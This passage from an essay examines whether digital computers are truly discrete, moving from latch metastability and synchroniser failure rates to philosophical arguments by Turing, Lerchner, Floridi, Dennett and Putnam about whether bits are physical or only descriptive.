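| Input changes F_D | 100 million per second | 1,000 per second |
| Window T_W | 20 ps | 200 ps |
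| τ | 10 ps | 100 ps |
| Entries into metastability | 2 million per second | 200 per second |
| Fraction lasting over one cycle | e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean time between failures | 4 × 10²⁹ years | about 110 seconds |

The first latch enters metastability ten thousand times as often as the second but still hardly ever fails, because it has 100τ to settle and the second has only 10τ. A real latch has slightly less than a full cycle to settle. If the register's own delay and the time during which the next register's input must be steady take up 100 ps, the mean time between failures falls from 4 × 10²⁹ years to about 2 × 10²⁵ years, still more than a thousand trillion times the age of the universe.

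Designers can make the second latch fail less often by adding registers, each of which gives the signal another cycle to settle. The formula gives 28 days between failures with two cycles and about 1,700 years with three. A system with a thousand synchronisers fails about a thousand times as often as a system with one.

According to Lamport's note on his paper with Palais, designers understood in the 1950s that no circuit could guarantee an outcome within a fixed time, then forgot it and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. *IEEE Transactions on Computers* still rejected the paper in 1976. Lamport writes that engineers did not believe their binary circuits could ever produce "1/2's", and that some computers of the time probably failed once or twice a week as a result. Ginosar opens his tutorial with a spacecraft whose power supply blew up during testing. Two synchronisers had received the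 same signal, but one had settled at 0 and the other at 1, which switched on too many units at once.

### Recent values, and a chip that avoids the choice

The formula is still in use. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) gives it with the warning that τ and the window vary with manufacturing process, voltage and temperature. Ginosar says τ used to shrink as transistors did but may increase in newer generations.

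In *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response*, Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2025) simulated a synchroniser latch for a chip made with an old 130-nanometre process and found a τ of 106 picoseconds. With a 1-gigahertz clock and the other figures from Ginosar's first example, such a latch would fail about every 6 milliseconds. But their chip has a much slower clock and leaves the latch far more time to settle.

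One circuit slows a chip's clock when the supply voltage suddenly drops, because the transistors then need longer to finish each step. Whether the voltage has dropped too far is a yes-or-no question about a continuous quantity, and the circuit has to respond within a cycle or two, which is too fast for an ordinary synchroniser. So the designers let the response vary continuously. If a latch settles late, part of the delay falls on one clock pulse and the rest on the next, so the circuit can delay a pulse partially instead of having to delay it fully or not at all.

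The latches in this circuit have an extra stage that keeps the output at a definite 0 while the voltages inside are near balance. If the latch then settles at 1, the output switches to 1 at an unpredictable time. The output is a valid bit except during the switch, and the uncertainty about its value has become uncertainty about its timing. Similarly, in ordinary registers, Ginosar considers it practically impossible to see a half-voltage at the output, because the gates after the metastable latch turn it into a 0 or a 1, which may later flip.

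Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, tested the finished chip with input voltages between 0 and 1 volt. The clock slowed at 0.5 volts but not at 0.6. They narrowed the threshold to between 0.574 and 0.575 volts, the limit of their equipment's precision. The clock pulses stayed clean throughout, but they could not tell whether any latch had become metastable, since ordinary noise would have looked the same from outside.

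They also explain why they didn't try to observe a very long episode. In their chip a latch has about 9 nanoseconds to settle. Even with τ at 300 ps, which they consider very pessimistic, only about one attempt in 10¹³ would last that long. At one attempt every 12.5 nanoseconds, they would have to wait more than a day for a single event. With the simulated τ, the wait would be around 10²¹ years. So for well-designed circuits, the longest times between failures are extrapolated from the exponential law, because no one can wait long enough to measure them.

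### Why most steps are safe

According to Lamport, digital computers are possible despite this proof because most steps of a computation don't have to turn a continuous range of inputs into a bit by a deadline. The clock keeps registers from reading a wire while its voltage is changing, so the voltage they read is either at or below the lower threshold or at or above the higher one. Step 3 of the proof fails for these inputs because there is a gap between the two ranges, so a continuous function can send one range to 0 and the other to 1 without taking a value in between.

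The output of each step then lies in one of the same two ranges, so the next step is safe too. Once its registers hold valid bits, a program that runs on a single clock with no outside signals need never run into Buridan's Principle.

The problem recurs when a signal arrives from outside the computer. A keyboard or a network card, for instance, signals the processor by setting a flag, which the processor checks between instructions. The device can set the flag at any time, including during the check. If the flag's voltage is then partway between 0 and 1, some circuits may read it as a 1 and others as a 0, and in Lamport's words the computer "stops acting like a digital device".

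The processor can respond now or one instruction later, as long as all its parts use the same result. One solution is to use the result of the check three instructions later, which gives the voltage time to settle. Another is to stop the processor until the latch has settled, however long that takes. The average wait would be short, but most processors run on a clock that doesn't pause for the latch.

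Even on ordinary steps, thermal noise could in principle push a settled voltage across the gap. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of that at any given moment is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the small transistor gate described earlier.

### Noise and quantum measurement

Lamport argues that noise does not solve the problem, though many people think it does because the slightest vibration knocks a ball off a knife edge. He agrees that noise makes it impossible to balance the ball there deliberately. But if the ball lands in a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall.

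The equation for the latch confirms this. Because the equation is linear, all the noise that arrives during an episode has the same effect as one random change to V₀. That change slows some latches by moving them closer to balance and speeds up others by moving them away from it. The chance that the changed V₀ lies within V₁·e^(−t/τ) of zero still shrinks by the same factor with each additional τ.

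The failure rate doesn't depend on whether a wire's voltage is defined as precisely as the tiny values in the formula. The calculation only requires the probability of V₀ to be spread smoothly around zero, and noise spreads it that way. *Metastability Measurements* explains that a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to a starting difference of about 10⁻¹⁵ of the supply voltage, too small for the rounded numbers in ordinary circuit simulators. On a 1-volt supply, that is less than a trillionth of the 1.6 millivolts that one extra electron adds to a small gate, and a wire's voltage probably isn't defined that precisely.

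The exact principle makes a claim about every possible deadline, so it depends on perfect continuity, which no experiment can establish. Lamport compares it to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Measurements of finite precision can confirm only that an orbit is close to an ellipse, or that a latch sometimes takes much longer than usual to settle. He says a clever test circuit can make a device that normally settles within a microsecond take milliseconds.

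Quantum mechanics might seem to avoid this problem, because some measurements have only discrete results. An electron's spin, measured along a given direction, is either up or down. Lamport imagines a device that uses this to read a flag. A magnet controlled by the flag sets an electron's spin, and a second magnet deflects the electron up into one detector or down into another. If the flag is changing at the time, nobody can predict which detector the electron will hit, but it seems bound to hit one of them within a fixed time.

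Measuring an electron's spin is not guaranteed to give one of two discrete results within a fixed time. A fixed reading time requires the electron to start within a limited region, and by the uncertainty principle its momentum then has no upper limit. It may therefore pass the second magnet too fast to be deflected properly and go between the detectors. The experimenter reads the spin, which has two values, from the electron's position, which is continuous. Real experiments of this kind produce two peaks, with a low but non-zero probability everywhere between them.

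Lamport proposes that, for any measurement completed in a bounded time, if results near x and near z are both possible, so is a result near any value between them. He admits he has no general argument for this. In the 2012 revision he cites a later analysis of the same kind of experiment that supports his conclusion, and says newer theories of quantum measurement may make a derivation possible. For quantum devices, then, the principle is a conjecture supported by one carefully studied example.

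### When a continuous system carries out a discrete computation

Buridan's Principle is about single outcomes. In *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024), Cotler and Rezchikov ask when a continuous system carries out a whole computation. They compare such systems with Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program.

Their definition starts with a rule φ that moves each point of a continuous space to another point. A configuration s is everything about the Turing machine at one moment, including its memory, and next(s) is the configuration one step later. An encoder E turns configurations into points of the space, and a decoder D turns points back into configurations, though some points may decode to nothing. The system carries out the computation if D(E(s)) = s for every configuration s, and if every point x that decodes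 to s satisfies

D(φᵏ(x)) = next(s)

Here φᵏ means applying φ k times, and k may depend on x. For continuous-time systems, Cotler and Rezchikov replace k with a waiting time.

Cotler and Rezchikov also require a limit on how long encoding and decoding take, and this limit may depend only on the length of the configuration. Without it, a system that only halves a number could count as a universal computer. In their example, the height of a point in a square records the machine's starting configuration. The point's distance from the left edge halves at each step, so that distance records how many steps have passed. The decoder reads both values, runs the universal machine for that many steps, and outputs the result, so all the computing happens in the decoder. Cotler and Rezchikov point out that many earlier papers on continuous computers set no such limit.

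A decoder is robust if each configuration corresponds to a solid region of the space, with the encoded point inside it, so that a small error in the starting point doesn't change the decoded configuration. Noise margins provide this tolerance in a chip. The regions are closed, meaning that they include their edges, and they cannot overlap. Separate closed regions can't fill a connected space, so some points must decode to nothing. Any robust way of reading bits from a continuous voltage must therefore leave a gap, such as the forbidden zone between the two voltage thresholds, although designers have some choice about where its edges lie.

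The main theorems concern which systems can be universal under these conditions.

- Some can. Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth, reversible motion of a disc that robustly carries out a universal computation, one application of φ per step.
- No system that preserves volume within a finite total volume can. A universal machine can count upwards forever, which needs infinitely many separate regions, each moving into the next. If the motion preserves volume, no region can be smaller than the one before, and they cannot all fit.
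- Structurally stable systems can't either. These are systems whose overall pattern of motion survives small changes to φ, and the theorem covers many strongly chaotic systems too. A universal machine can hold any number of different configurations unchanged, and each needs a region that the motion never leaves. Every such region must contain at least one of the basic patterns into which the long-term motion divides, and these systems have only finitely many.

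Cotler and Rezchikov also prove a time limit for structurally stable motions of a line segment. If the decoder is efficient and each step of the computation takes a fixed number of applications of φ, any computation that halts does so within a number of steps that one can calculate from the input's length. They conjecture that typical smooth systems can't be robustly universal.

These results do not rule out ordinary computers, which have finite memory. A chip with b latches needs at most 2ᵇ stable states, and a structurally stable system can have that many. The volume theorem does not apply to the latches, because they give off heat as they settle and narrow a wide range of starting voltages to a small one.

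The universal disc would be much harder to build. It packs infinitely many regions into a finite area, so the regions for long configurations, and the errors they can tolerate, become arbitrarily small. Chips avoid this by storing each additional bit in a separate latch with the same noise margin as the others.

Once the space and the rule φ are fixed, whether an easy and robust decoder exists for a given computation is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on who describes the system. For some systems and computations, none exists. The definition gives less support to the view that computation is discrete in time. It requires the right configuration after k applications of φ, or after the waiting time, but places no condition on the points in between. The waiting time is chosen along with the decoder, much as a chip's designers choose the length of a clock cycle.

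### Exact and nearly exact discreteness

If a latch's motion is continuous and its input can change, it cannot be guaranteed to hold exactly 0 or 1 at every tick. But designers can bring the probability that a well-designed latch holds a valid bit by the deadline as close to 1 as they like by waiting longer. In Ginosar's first example, metastability failures are 4 × 10²⁹ years apart, while the median faulty processor in Google's tests gave a wrong answer about every 50 days. Metastability is therefore a poor reason for calling the bits in a well-designed chip unreal, unless a real division between 0 and 1 must have no exceptions, which the theorems don't settle.

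## Arguments over whether digital discreteness is a fact or a fiction

Engineers can measure how reliably a latch settles at one of two voltages, but philosophers disagree about whether that reliability makes the machine discrete or only makes it convenient to describe as discrete. Much of the disagreement goes back to one page by Alan Turing.

### Turing's convenient fiction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, classed digital computers as "discrete state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. The states differ enough that people can ignore the possibility of confusing them. But strictly speaking, he added, no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. He called it "a convenient fiction" that a light switch must be definitely on or definitely off. The switch has positions in between, but for most purposes people can forget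 about them.

He then described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the three positions. A table describes the whole machine. With the lever off, position 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and with the lever on, each position leads to itself. The table has no entry for 60 degrees, though the wheel passes through 60 degrees between one position and the next.

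A few lines later Turing added a point that people quote less often. In the universe as a whole, he wrote, tiny differences can have huge effects. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Turing said that discrete state machines, actual as well as idealised, don't behave like that. If you know the state of one fairly accurately now, he argued, you can know it fairly accurately any number of steps later.

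Whether errors grow or shrink in a system depends on its physics. In a system where errors double at each step, an error grows about a billionfold in 30 steps. In a chain of gates that each cut an error to a fifth of its size, an error of 100 millivolts (mV) falls below 1 mV after three gates. Both systems can be continuous, and describing them differently doesn't change how their errors behave.

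Turing's claim holds only for errors that are small in volts and leave every bit unchanged. If an error flips a bit, the program may do something completely different. Even a microvolt error can change a bit when a latch is near its balance point.

So the fiction in Turing's example is that the switch has no positions between on and off, though it does come to rest only in those two. A page earlier, he had also used the phrase "convenient fiction" for the book of rules that a human clerk supposedly follows when calculating. Real clerks remember what to do instead of using a book, but they do calculate in a regular way.

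### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives a detailed argument that a computer's symbolic states belong to the description. He works at Google DeepMind but states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His target is computational functionalism, the view that having the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

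1. A machine carries out a computation only under a mapping f from its physical states to abstract states.
2. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in a creature that has formed it from its own experience.
3. The mapping therefore exists only in the mind of such a creature, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker.
4. Since computation needs an experiencing mapmaker, it can't be what produces experience in the first place.

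Lerchner distinguishes discretization from alphabetization. In *discretization*, a physical system settles into stable states, such as a transistor holding at 5 volts. In *alphabetization*, those states are assigned to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. He counts discretization as a property of the hardware, but says that physics doesn't supply the alphabet and that only a mapmaker can alphabetize.

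Lerchner seems to concede here that the hardware is discrete in value. If a latch settles at one of two voltages on its own, it already has two separate resting states, and the mapmaker only has to name them. But Lerchner gives the mapmaker a larger role. In his example, a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. The rise is a real electrical event with real effects, but nothing has happened in the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol.

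But the circuit also responds to them in nearly the same way. The 1-volt inverter described earlier turns a 350 mV range of inputs into an output range of at most 56 mV. Someone who had never heard of bits could discover this with a voltmeter. Lerchner himself writes that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a physical threshold. A gate with a threshold already sorts voltages into groups.

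Lerchner also makes an argument he calls the melody paradox. A device steps through a series of stable voltages. The series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise, depending on the key a mapmaker uses to interpret it. Nothing in the voltages favours one key over the others, so he concludes that the computation isn't in the device.

Most of these readings share the same series of discrete states and differ only in what the states stand for, so they give no reason to doubt the states themselves. The states also limit which readings are possible. Suppose the voltages are high, high, low, and the key makes them C, C, D. No fixed key could turn them into the backwards melody, D, C, C, because the high voltage would have to mean D the first time and C the second. A listener could read the record from its end, but would then be reading the same states in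 another order.

Lerchner gets the reading as noise differently, by changing how finely the mapmaker divides the voltages, so this reading is relevant to whether the circuit itself has a preferred division.

### Replies to Lerchner, and replies to the replies

In a published response to Lerchner, Alex Bogdan questions the second step of the argument. He says Lerchner assumes that only a conscious creature can have concepts, which risks settling the matter by definition. The objection leaves open how much of a computation is physical.

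Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation addresses that more directly. It holds that a computer manipulates digits, which are physical states that the machine's own organisation distinguishes from one another and which need not represent anything. Lerchner replies that this account still depends on a mapmaker but hides it, since someone has to group the stable states into an alphabet.

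*From Maps to Metabolism* supports him with an argument about types. Two machines made of different materials can run the same computation, so the computation must be something they share. They share membership in a class, which is an abstraction, and someone has to say which systems belong to it. But by the same reasoning, bats and whales share only their membership in the class of mammals, which biologists had to define, and both fed milk to their young before anyone defined that class.

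A footnote in the same paper concedes that more of digital computation is physical than the main text suggests. It borrows the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals, which belong to the physical world, and symbols, which belong to the human world of meaning. One of its examples of a signal is 5 volts in a digital circuit, and it adds that digital signals can combine by AND, OR and NOT while remaining physical. On that account, the separate levels and the logic are both physical, and only the meaning requires a person.

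A more general worry is that any exact description of a physical thing is an idealization. Michael Kirchhoff argues in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that computational models of the brain are too idealized to be literally true of it. Egan objects in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that every physical system is noisy, so by the same reasoning laptops wouldn't literally compute either.

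In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley points out that continuous descriptions are idealizations too. In the standard equations for a nerve impulse, the voltage changes smoothly, though it comes from the flow of separate ions. If idealization made a description untrue, it would be unclear whether a nerve fibre is ever literally at 45 millivolts. So someone who rejects bits because they are idealized can't then treat the smooth voltage as literally true.

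Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, denies that his view rules out physical computers. His example is a formula that models of vision use to find edges in an image. The formula requires exact derivatives and infinitely precise numbers, so a computer can't compute it exactly but can approximate the result to any finite precision. He concludes that no physical system can implement an idealized formal description, though it may come close.

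This works for formulas about real numbers, but a logic gate's rule concerns which range a voltage falls in, and an imperfect machine can follow such a rule exactly. NOT turns 0 into 1. The inverter here counts voltages below 350 mV as 0 and voltages above 514 mV as 1, so if it receives 40 mV and puts out 961 mV, it has followed the rule exactly. Saying that the wire is at exactly 1 volt would be an idealization.

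### Success without qualification

Haugeland bases his account of digital devices on procedures that can succeed completely, which he calls *positive*. Shooting a basketball through a hoop is positive, because the ball can go all the way through even if it touches the rim, but cutting a board exactly two metres long is not, because a carpenter can only get close. Haugeland counts a device as digital if it has a set of types and its procedures for writing and reading tokens of those types are both positive and reliable under suitable conditions.

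In a chip, the noise margin makes the reading reliable. Haugeland regarded "digital" as an ordinary engineering notion, a way of coping with noise and drift that would make no sense in a world without them.

In practice, this allows exact copying. If each copy of an analog sound recording is made from the last and adds an independent random error of 1 percent, the hundredth copy is off by about 10 percent. The hundredth copy of a computer file is normally identical to the original. The hardware removes small errors each time it reads the file, before it writes the next copy, and it does this whether or not anyone interprets the file.

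*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) addresses whether a system's physical dynamics implement an abstract rule under a "physically meaningful abstraction". On one reading, an abstraction is physically meaningful if the circuit itself preserves the distinctions the abstraction makes.

We can also divide the voltages more finely, calling those up to 100 mV "low" and those between 100 and 350 mV "lowish". But two of the inverters described above, one after the other, bring every voltage in either range to 65 mV or less, which is low. A latch made from those inverters can therefore store whether its voltage was low or high, but not whether it was low or lowish.

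That answers the part of the melody paradox that depends on how finely one divides the voltages. Some finer alphabets are unavailable because the circuit erases the distinctions they need. Coarser alphabets are still available, and so are stranger regroupings of voltages, which are the subject of the triviality arguments.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a reason to count a division that predicts well as part of the world. Roughly, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail and still supports predictions. The pattern can exist even if nobody has noticed it, and it can survive some noise.

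One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to simple rules. A group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Predicting where gliders will be takes far less work by tracking them than by calculating every cell. Gliders are real, even though the rules of the game are stated only in terms of cells.

Bits pass this test easily. To predict what a 64-bit register in a working chip will hold next, an engineer needs only the relevant bits and the logic between them. A prediction from voltages would need the voltage on every wire to several decimal places, the temperature, and the properties of every transistor, and would nearly always give the same 64 bits. In the chip that made mistakes only above 59 °C, the bits alone stopped predicting the result, so engineers can test whether the pattern holds.

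Not every grouping is a real pattern. Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, quote an example from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who also use real patterns to decide what exists. Someone could name the combination of their left nostril, the capital of Namibia and Miles Davis's last trumpet solo, but it wouldn't be a real pattern, because grouping the three tells you nothing you couldn't learn from each separately. A class of voltages that joined 0–20 mV with 610–640 mV would be just as useless for predicting what an inverter does next.

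Dennett called his position a mild realism. A defender of the description view may object that it is too weak to show that discreteness is physical, since people make the predictions and a pattern may be useful only to them. But a latch's attractors, which explain why the predictions work, return it to the same voltage after a disturbance even when nobody is predicting anything.

### Vague borders and conditions

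One objection to calling this kind of discreteness a physical fact is that its borders are vague. Engineers can reasonably move the highest voltage that counts as a valid 0 up or down by tens of millivolts, and Buridan's Principle implies that, for any deadline, some inputs will leave a latch that has not settled on 0 or 1.

Mount Everest also has a vague boundary. Berto and Tagliabue discuss it as a standard case, in which some rock clearly belongs to the mountain, some clearly doesn't, and some is borderline. Few people infer that there is no mountain, or that there may be no valley between it and the next one. In a latch, the boundary between the two states is the balance point, and thermal noise blurs it without removing the two resting voltages.

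The other objection is that bits exist only under certain conditions. A latch needs power, enough gain, and a closed loop. But water is liquid only within a range of temperatures and pressures, and its being liquid is still a physical fact. The conditions do mean that "this chip is discrete" is short for "this chip is discrete while it is running within its limits." Thompson's evolved circuit shows how much discreteness depends on the way the parts are arranged, since its cells were made for ordinary logic but came to work in a way that no description in bits could explain.

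Memory chips make the objection harder to dismiss. A DRAM cell has no feedback, so on its own it lacks the two attractors of a latch, but with its refresh circuits it behaves much as if it had them. The answer therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, as *From Maps to Metabolism* says of computation in general.

A flash memory cell traps a charge that can take almost any value within its range. Many solid-state drives store one bit per cell when writing quickly and later store three bits in the same kind of cell. The drive distinguishes two levels of charge in the first case and eight in the second, and nothing about the trapped charge determines which number of levels is correct.

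This is the best example for the view that someone or something has to impose the alphabet. But while the drive is running, a circuit with its own thresholds imposes it. The number of levels is a fact about the cell together with the circuits that write and read it. Engineers chose those circuits, but the number of levels is still a fact about the device, just as the number of gears on a bicycle is a fact about the bicycle even though engineers chose it.

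Attractors explain discreteness in value. Discreteness in time is better compared to a heartbeat. The pressure in the heart changes continuously and a beat has no exact first instant, but people can still count the beats, about 70 a minute, and get the same number. Similarly, the number of times a register takes in a new value during a second is a fact about the register, even though no update is instantaneous.

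### Floridi's four angels

In *Against digital ontology*, Floridi (2009) rejects the question in a different way. He and his critics use "digital" for discrete and "analogue" for continuous. He argues against the theory that the universe is ultimately discrete, but he thinks it is just as mistaken to call it ultimately continuous. In his view, discreteness and continuity both belong to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that someone has chosen to observe.

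He illustrates these levels with traffic lights. For a driver in Rome, the light has three values: red, amber and green. A driver in Oxford needs a fourth, because red and amber sometimes show together. Someone building the light might instead record wavelengths, which vary continuously. All three describe the lights correctly, using variables that suit their purposes.

Floridi's main argument is a thought experiment with four angels.

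- Michael can inspect reality directly. He cuts it again and again with an infinitely thin sword. If the sword never slips through a gap, reality is continuous, and if it does, reality is discrete.
- Gabriel takes whatever Michael finds and turns it into a continuous world of appearances, using a digital-to-analogue converter if necessary.
- Raphael observes only what Gabriel passes on. He can study it at endlessly many levels of abstraction, and he never learns what Michael found.
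- Uriel builds a wheel of converters that alternate between digital-to-analogue and analogue-to-digital. Whether Raphael sees something discrete or continuous now depends on where he stands.

Floridi concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the system in itself is discrete or continuous. He compares the wheel to the double-slit experiment, in which electrons behave like particles when one slit is open and produce a wave pattern when both are open.

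Fresco and Staines (2014), in *A revised attack on computational ontology*, argue that Floridi's thought experiment supports at most the claim that reality *could* be neither digital nor analogue. To conclude that reality *is* neither, he needs the premise that being digital or analogue is a feature of levels of abstraction and never of the thing described. They think he asserts the second half of this premise without good support.

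Recorded music illustrates the gap. You can convert the groove of a vinyl record into a digital file, and the file back into a smooth signal for a loudspeaker. A listener in the next room may not be able to tell which source is playing, but the groove and the file still differ. The conversions also aren't symmetrical. If the noise is low enough, you can convert a file to a smooth signal and recover it exactly, but converting a smooth signal to a file loses whatever the rounding removes. Floridi says only that this loss can be as small as one needs.

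Berto and Tagliabue also object that if the world were discrete, Gabriel couldn't really make a continuous one from it, because a discrete world has nowhere to store continuous information. His output would only look continuous, and Raphael might eventually find that out.

Berto and Tagliabue also ask what would have to be true for Floridi's question to be meaningless. The statement that everything consists of parts that have no further parts seems to be a claim about the world, and so does its rival, that everything can be divided without end. To deny this, Floridi would have to say that having parts is itself only a feature of our descriptions. He would also have trouble with counting, because Michael's sword in effect measures how many things there are. If the result is meaningless, there is no such number. Berto and Tagliabue see only two ways to defend that conclusion, and both require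 changes to the logic of identity that most logicians would resist.

Both sides cite Turing in support. He says that we can "profitably" think of many machines as discrete, and Floridi takes this as a remark about levels of abstraction. Berto and Tagliabue answer that Turing also says everything *really* moves continuously, which is a claim about the world. Their reading fits the sentence better. Both sides stop quoting before Turing's point about small errors. That point fits neither position perfectly, because it attributes to actual machines a stability that doesn't depend on how we think of them.

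Floridi's approach is more plausible for a computer than for the universe, because we can inspect the hardware ourselves and don't need to imagine an angel doing it. Fresco and Staines themselves describe an ordinary computer in this way. At one level, it moves from state S₁ to state S₂ without settling on anything in between. At the electrical level, the voltage changes continuously from, say, 0.5 to 1.5 volts. The two descriptions are compatible because the voltage can pass through 1 volt without settling there.

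One does have to say which variable one means before asking whether it is discrete, but it doesn't follow that the person asking decides the answer. A driver in Rome decides to pay attention to a traffic light's colour and ignore its brightness, but doesn't decide whether the light is red. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, Floridi's levels of abstraction are a method for making models and leave open what the modelled thing is like, while Lerchner's claim is about what exists. Read as a method, Floridi's approach is compatible with the attractors.

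### Digital machines and discrete ones

Nelson Goodman ties "digital" to "discrete" in his account of representation, which Lewis and Maley reject. He calls a scheme of representation digital if its values have gaps between them and a reader can tell them apart, and analog if there is always another value between any two.

Lewis's counterexample is an analog computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. In one version, a contact slides smoothly along a wire, so the resistance can take any value in its range. In another, a switch with very many positions sets how many 1-ohm resistors are in the circuit, so 34 ohms represents the number 34. The switch version is digital by Goodman's test, but Lewis considers both versions analog because both represent a number by an amount of resistance. He says he doesn't know which kind of resistor such computers actually use, but his argument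 doesn't depend on it.

Haugeland's test gives a different result again. If a machine can set and read the switch without error, the switch's positions are tokens that the machine can write and read positively and reliably. The test therefore identifies reliable discreteness but doesn't determine whether the number 34 is represented as an amount or as a string of digits. Maley's and Lewis's accounts are about how the number is represented.

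A chip has the opposite mismatch. Its representation is digital, but the voltages on its wires, like the position of the sliding contact, can take any value in their range. Continuous voltages therefore don't show that computers aren't digital, nor does being digital show that computers are physically discrete.

### Atoms of matter and atoms of time

Turing took it for granted that everything moves continuously, but physicists are less sure. Floridi quotes Edward Fredkin, a pioneer of digital physics, who listed matter, electric charge and angular momentum as obviously discrete. Fredkin thought it unclear whether space, time, momentum and energy are also discrete.

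Quantum theory doesn't settle whether the physical world is discrete or continuous. An electron bound to an atom has separate energy levels, but a free electron can have any energy in a continuous range. The theory also describes quantum states as changing smoothly between measurements. Berto and Tagliabue cite David Deutsch and Lucien Hardy, who hold that quantum mechanics fits a continuous world even better than classical physics does, but they also cite researchers who model spacetime as discrete at the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres.

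Digital physics is the boldest version of the discrete view. Konrad Zuse, who built one of the first programmable computers, suggested in the 1960s that the universe is a discrete computer. Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram developed similar ideas with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules, as in the Game of Life. Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe, if treated as a computer, could have performed 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

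According to Floridi, most physicists ignore or doubt these ideas. Steven Weinberg compared Wolfram to a carpenter who looks at the moon and supposes it is made of wood. But the ideas would be hard to disprove, because a discrete system with small enough steps can imitate a continuous one as closely as any experiment can check.

If digital physics is true, Turing's statement that everything moves continuously is false, and Lerchner's premise that physical reality is inherently continuous would need revising. Lerchner allows in a footnote that physics may be quantized at the smallest scale, but replies that turning quantum states into the symbols of an ordinary computer would still take a mapmaker. One can accept that the smallest steps of nature would not be the bits of a computer without accepting that a mapmaker is needed. Similarly, the number of electrons on a transistor gate doesn't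 determine where a 0 ends and a 1 begins.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made the same point about time in an online discussion of experience and duration. He wrote that even if time consisted of indivisible atoms, they wouldn't have to correspond to the steps of a computation. Changing the clock speed would spread the same computation over more or fewer atoms of time.

Even in a perfectly continuous universe, a ring of two inverters would still have two resting voltages, because those voltages depend on the shape of the transfer curve. The answer for a chip therefore doesn't depend on whether the universe is ultimately discrete.

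### What "only in the description" can mean

People who call a computer discrete only in its description may mean that the voltages on its wires have no gap corresponding to the one between 0 and 1. That is true, because a wire can be at 430 mV and passes through that voltage whenever its bit changes. This is the fiction Turing had in mind, and nothing in Haugeland or Dennett contradicts the point.

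They may mean that people decide what the states stand for, which is also true. Engineers could let the low voltage stand for 1 and the high voltage for 0, and an AND gate would become an OR gate without any change to its wiring. Lerchner's argument is strongest on this point. People also decide exactly where the voltage range for a valid 0 ends, within limits that the inverter's curve sets.

A powered latch has separate states whether or not anyone groups its voltages, because the circuit erases small differences within each voltage range and keeps the difference between the ranges. Lerchner's own account of discretization allows for this. The much stronger claim that a circuit would have no separate states if nobody grouped its voltages is close to true for the charge in a flash cell if one considers the cell alone, but even there it is false once one includes the circuits that read the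 cell.

Floridi's claim that nothing is discrete except at some level of abstraction is right in a modest sense. One has to specify the quantity, the part of the machine and the operating conditions before asking whether the quantity is discrete. Engineers can then measure whether it has separate stable values, and they can be wrong about it.

Discreteness in time depends more on the description. Every bit takes time to change, so instantaneous jumps are a fiction even in the best chip. On a chip with one clock, the program's steps correspond to rises in the clock signal, which are physical events that anyone can count. On a chip with several clocks, or none, the whole machine has no such single sequence until someone chooses how to line up the steps of its parts.

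## Proofs that anything computes everything, and the replies

A latch has two resting voltages whether or not anyone describes it, but that doesn't settle which program a chip full of latches is running. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table specifying which state follows which. If the proof works, a rock runs the same programs as a brain, and it is pointless to ask which program a chip is running. Putnam had proposed computational functionalism about twenty years earlier, and he took the proof as a reason to give it up.

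### Putnam's proof

We can try the proof on Turing's three-position wheel, which clicks once a second from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 while its lever is off. Putnam's method maps six seconds of the wheel's motion onto six seconds of a rock's existence. The steps below follow the passages from Putnam's appendix quoted in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996).

1. Call the complete physical state of the rock at a moment, down to the last detail, its maximal state. Light and gravity from some steadily changing source always reach the rock, so Putnam assumes that it is in a different maximal state at every moment.
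2. Divide the six seconds into six intervals of one second. Let r₁ be the set of all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first second, r₂ the set for the next second, and so on up to r₆. Since no maximal state occurs twice, the sets don't overlap.
3. Join the sets with "or". The rock is in state a if it is in r₁ or r₄, in state b if it is in r₂ or r₅, and in state c if it is in r₃ or r₆.
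4. Let the mapping f assign position 1 to a, position 2 to b, and position 3 to c.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of maximal states | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ |
| State of the rock | a | b | c | a | b | c |
| Position of the wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

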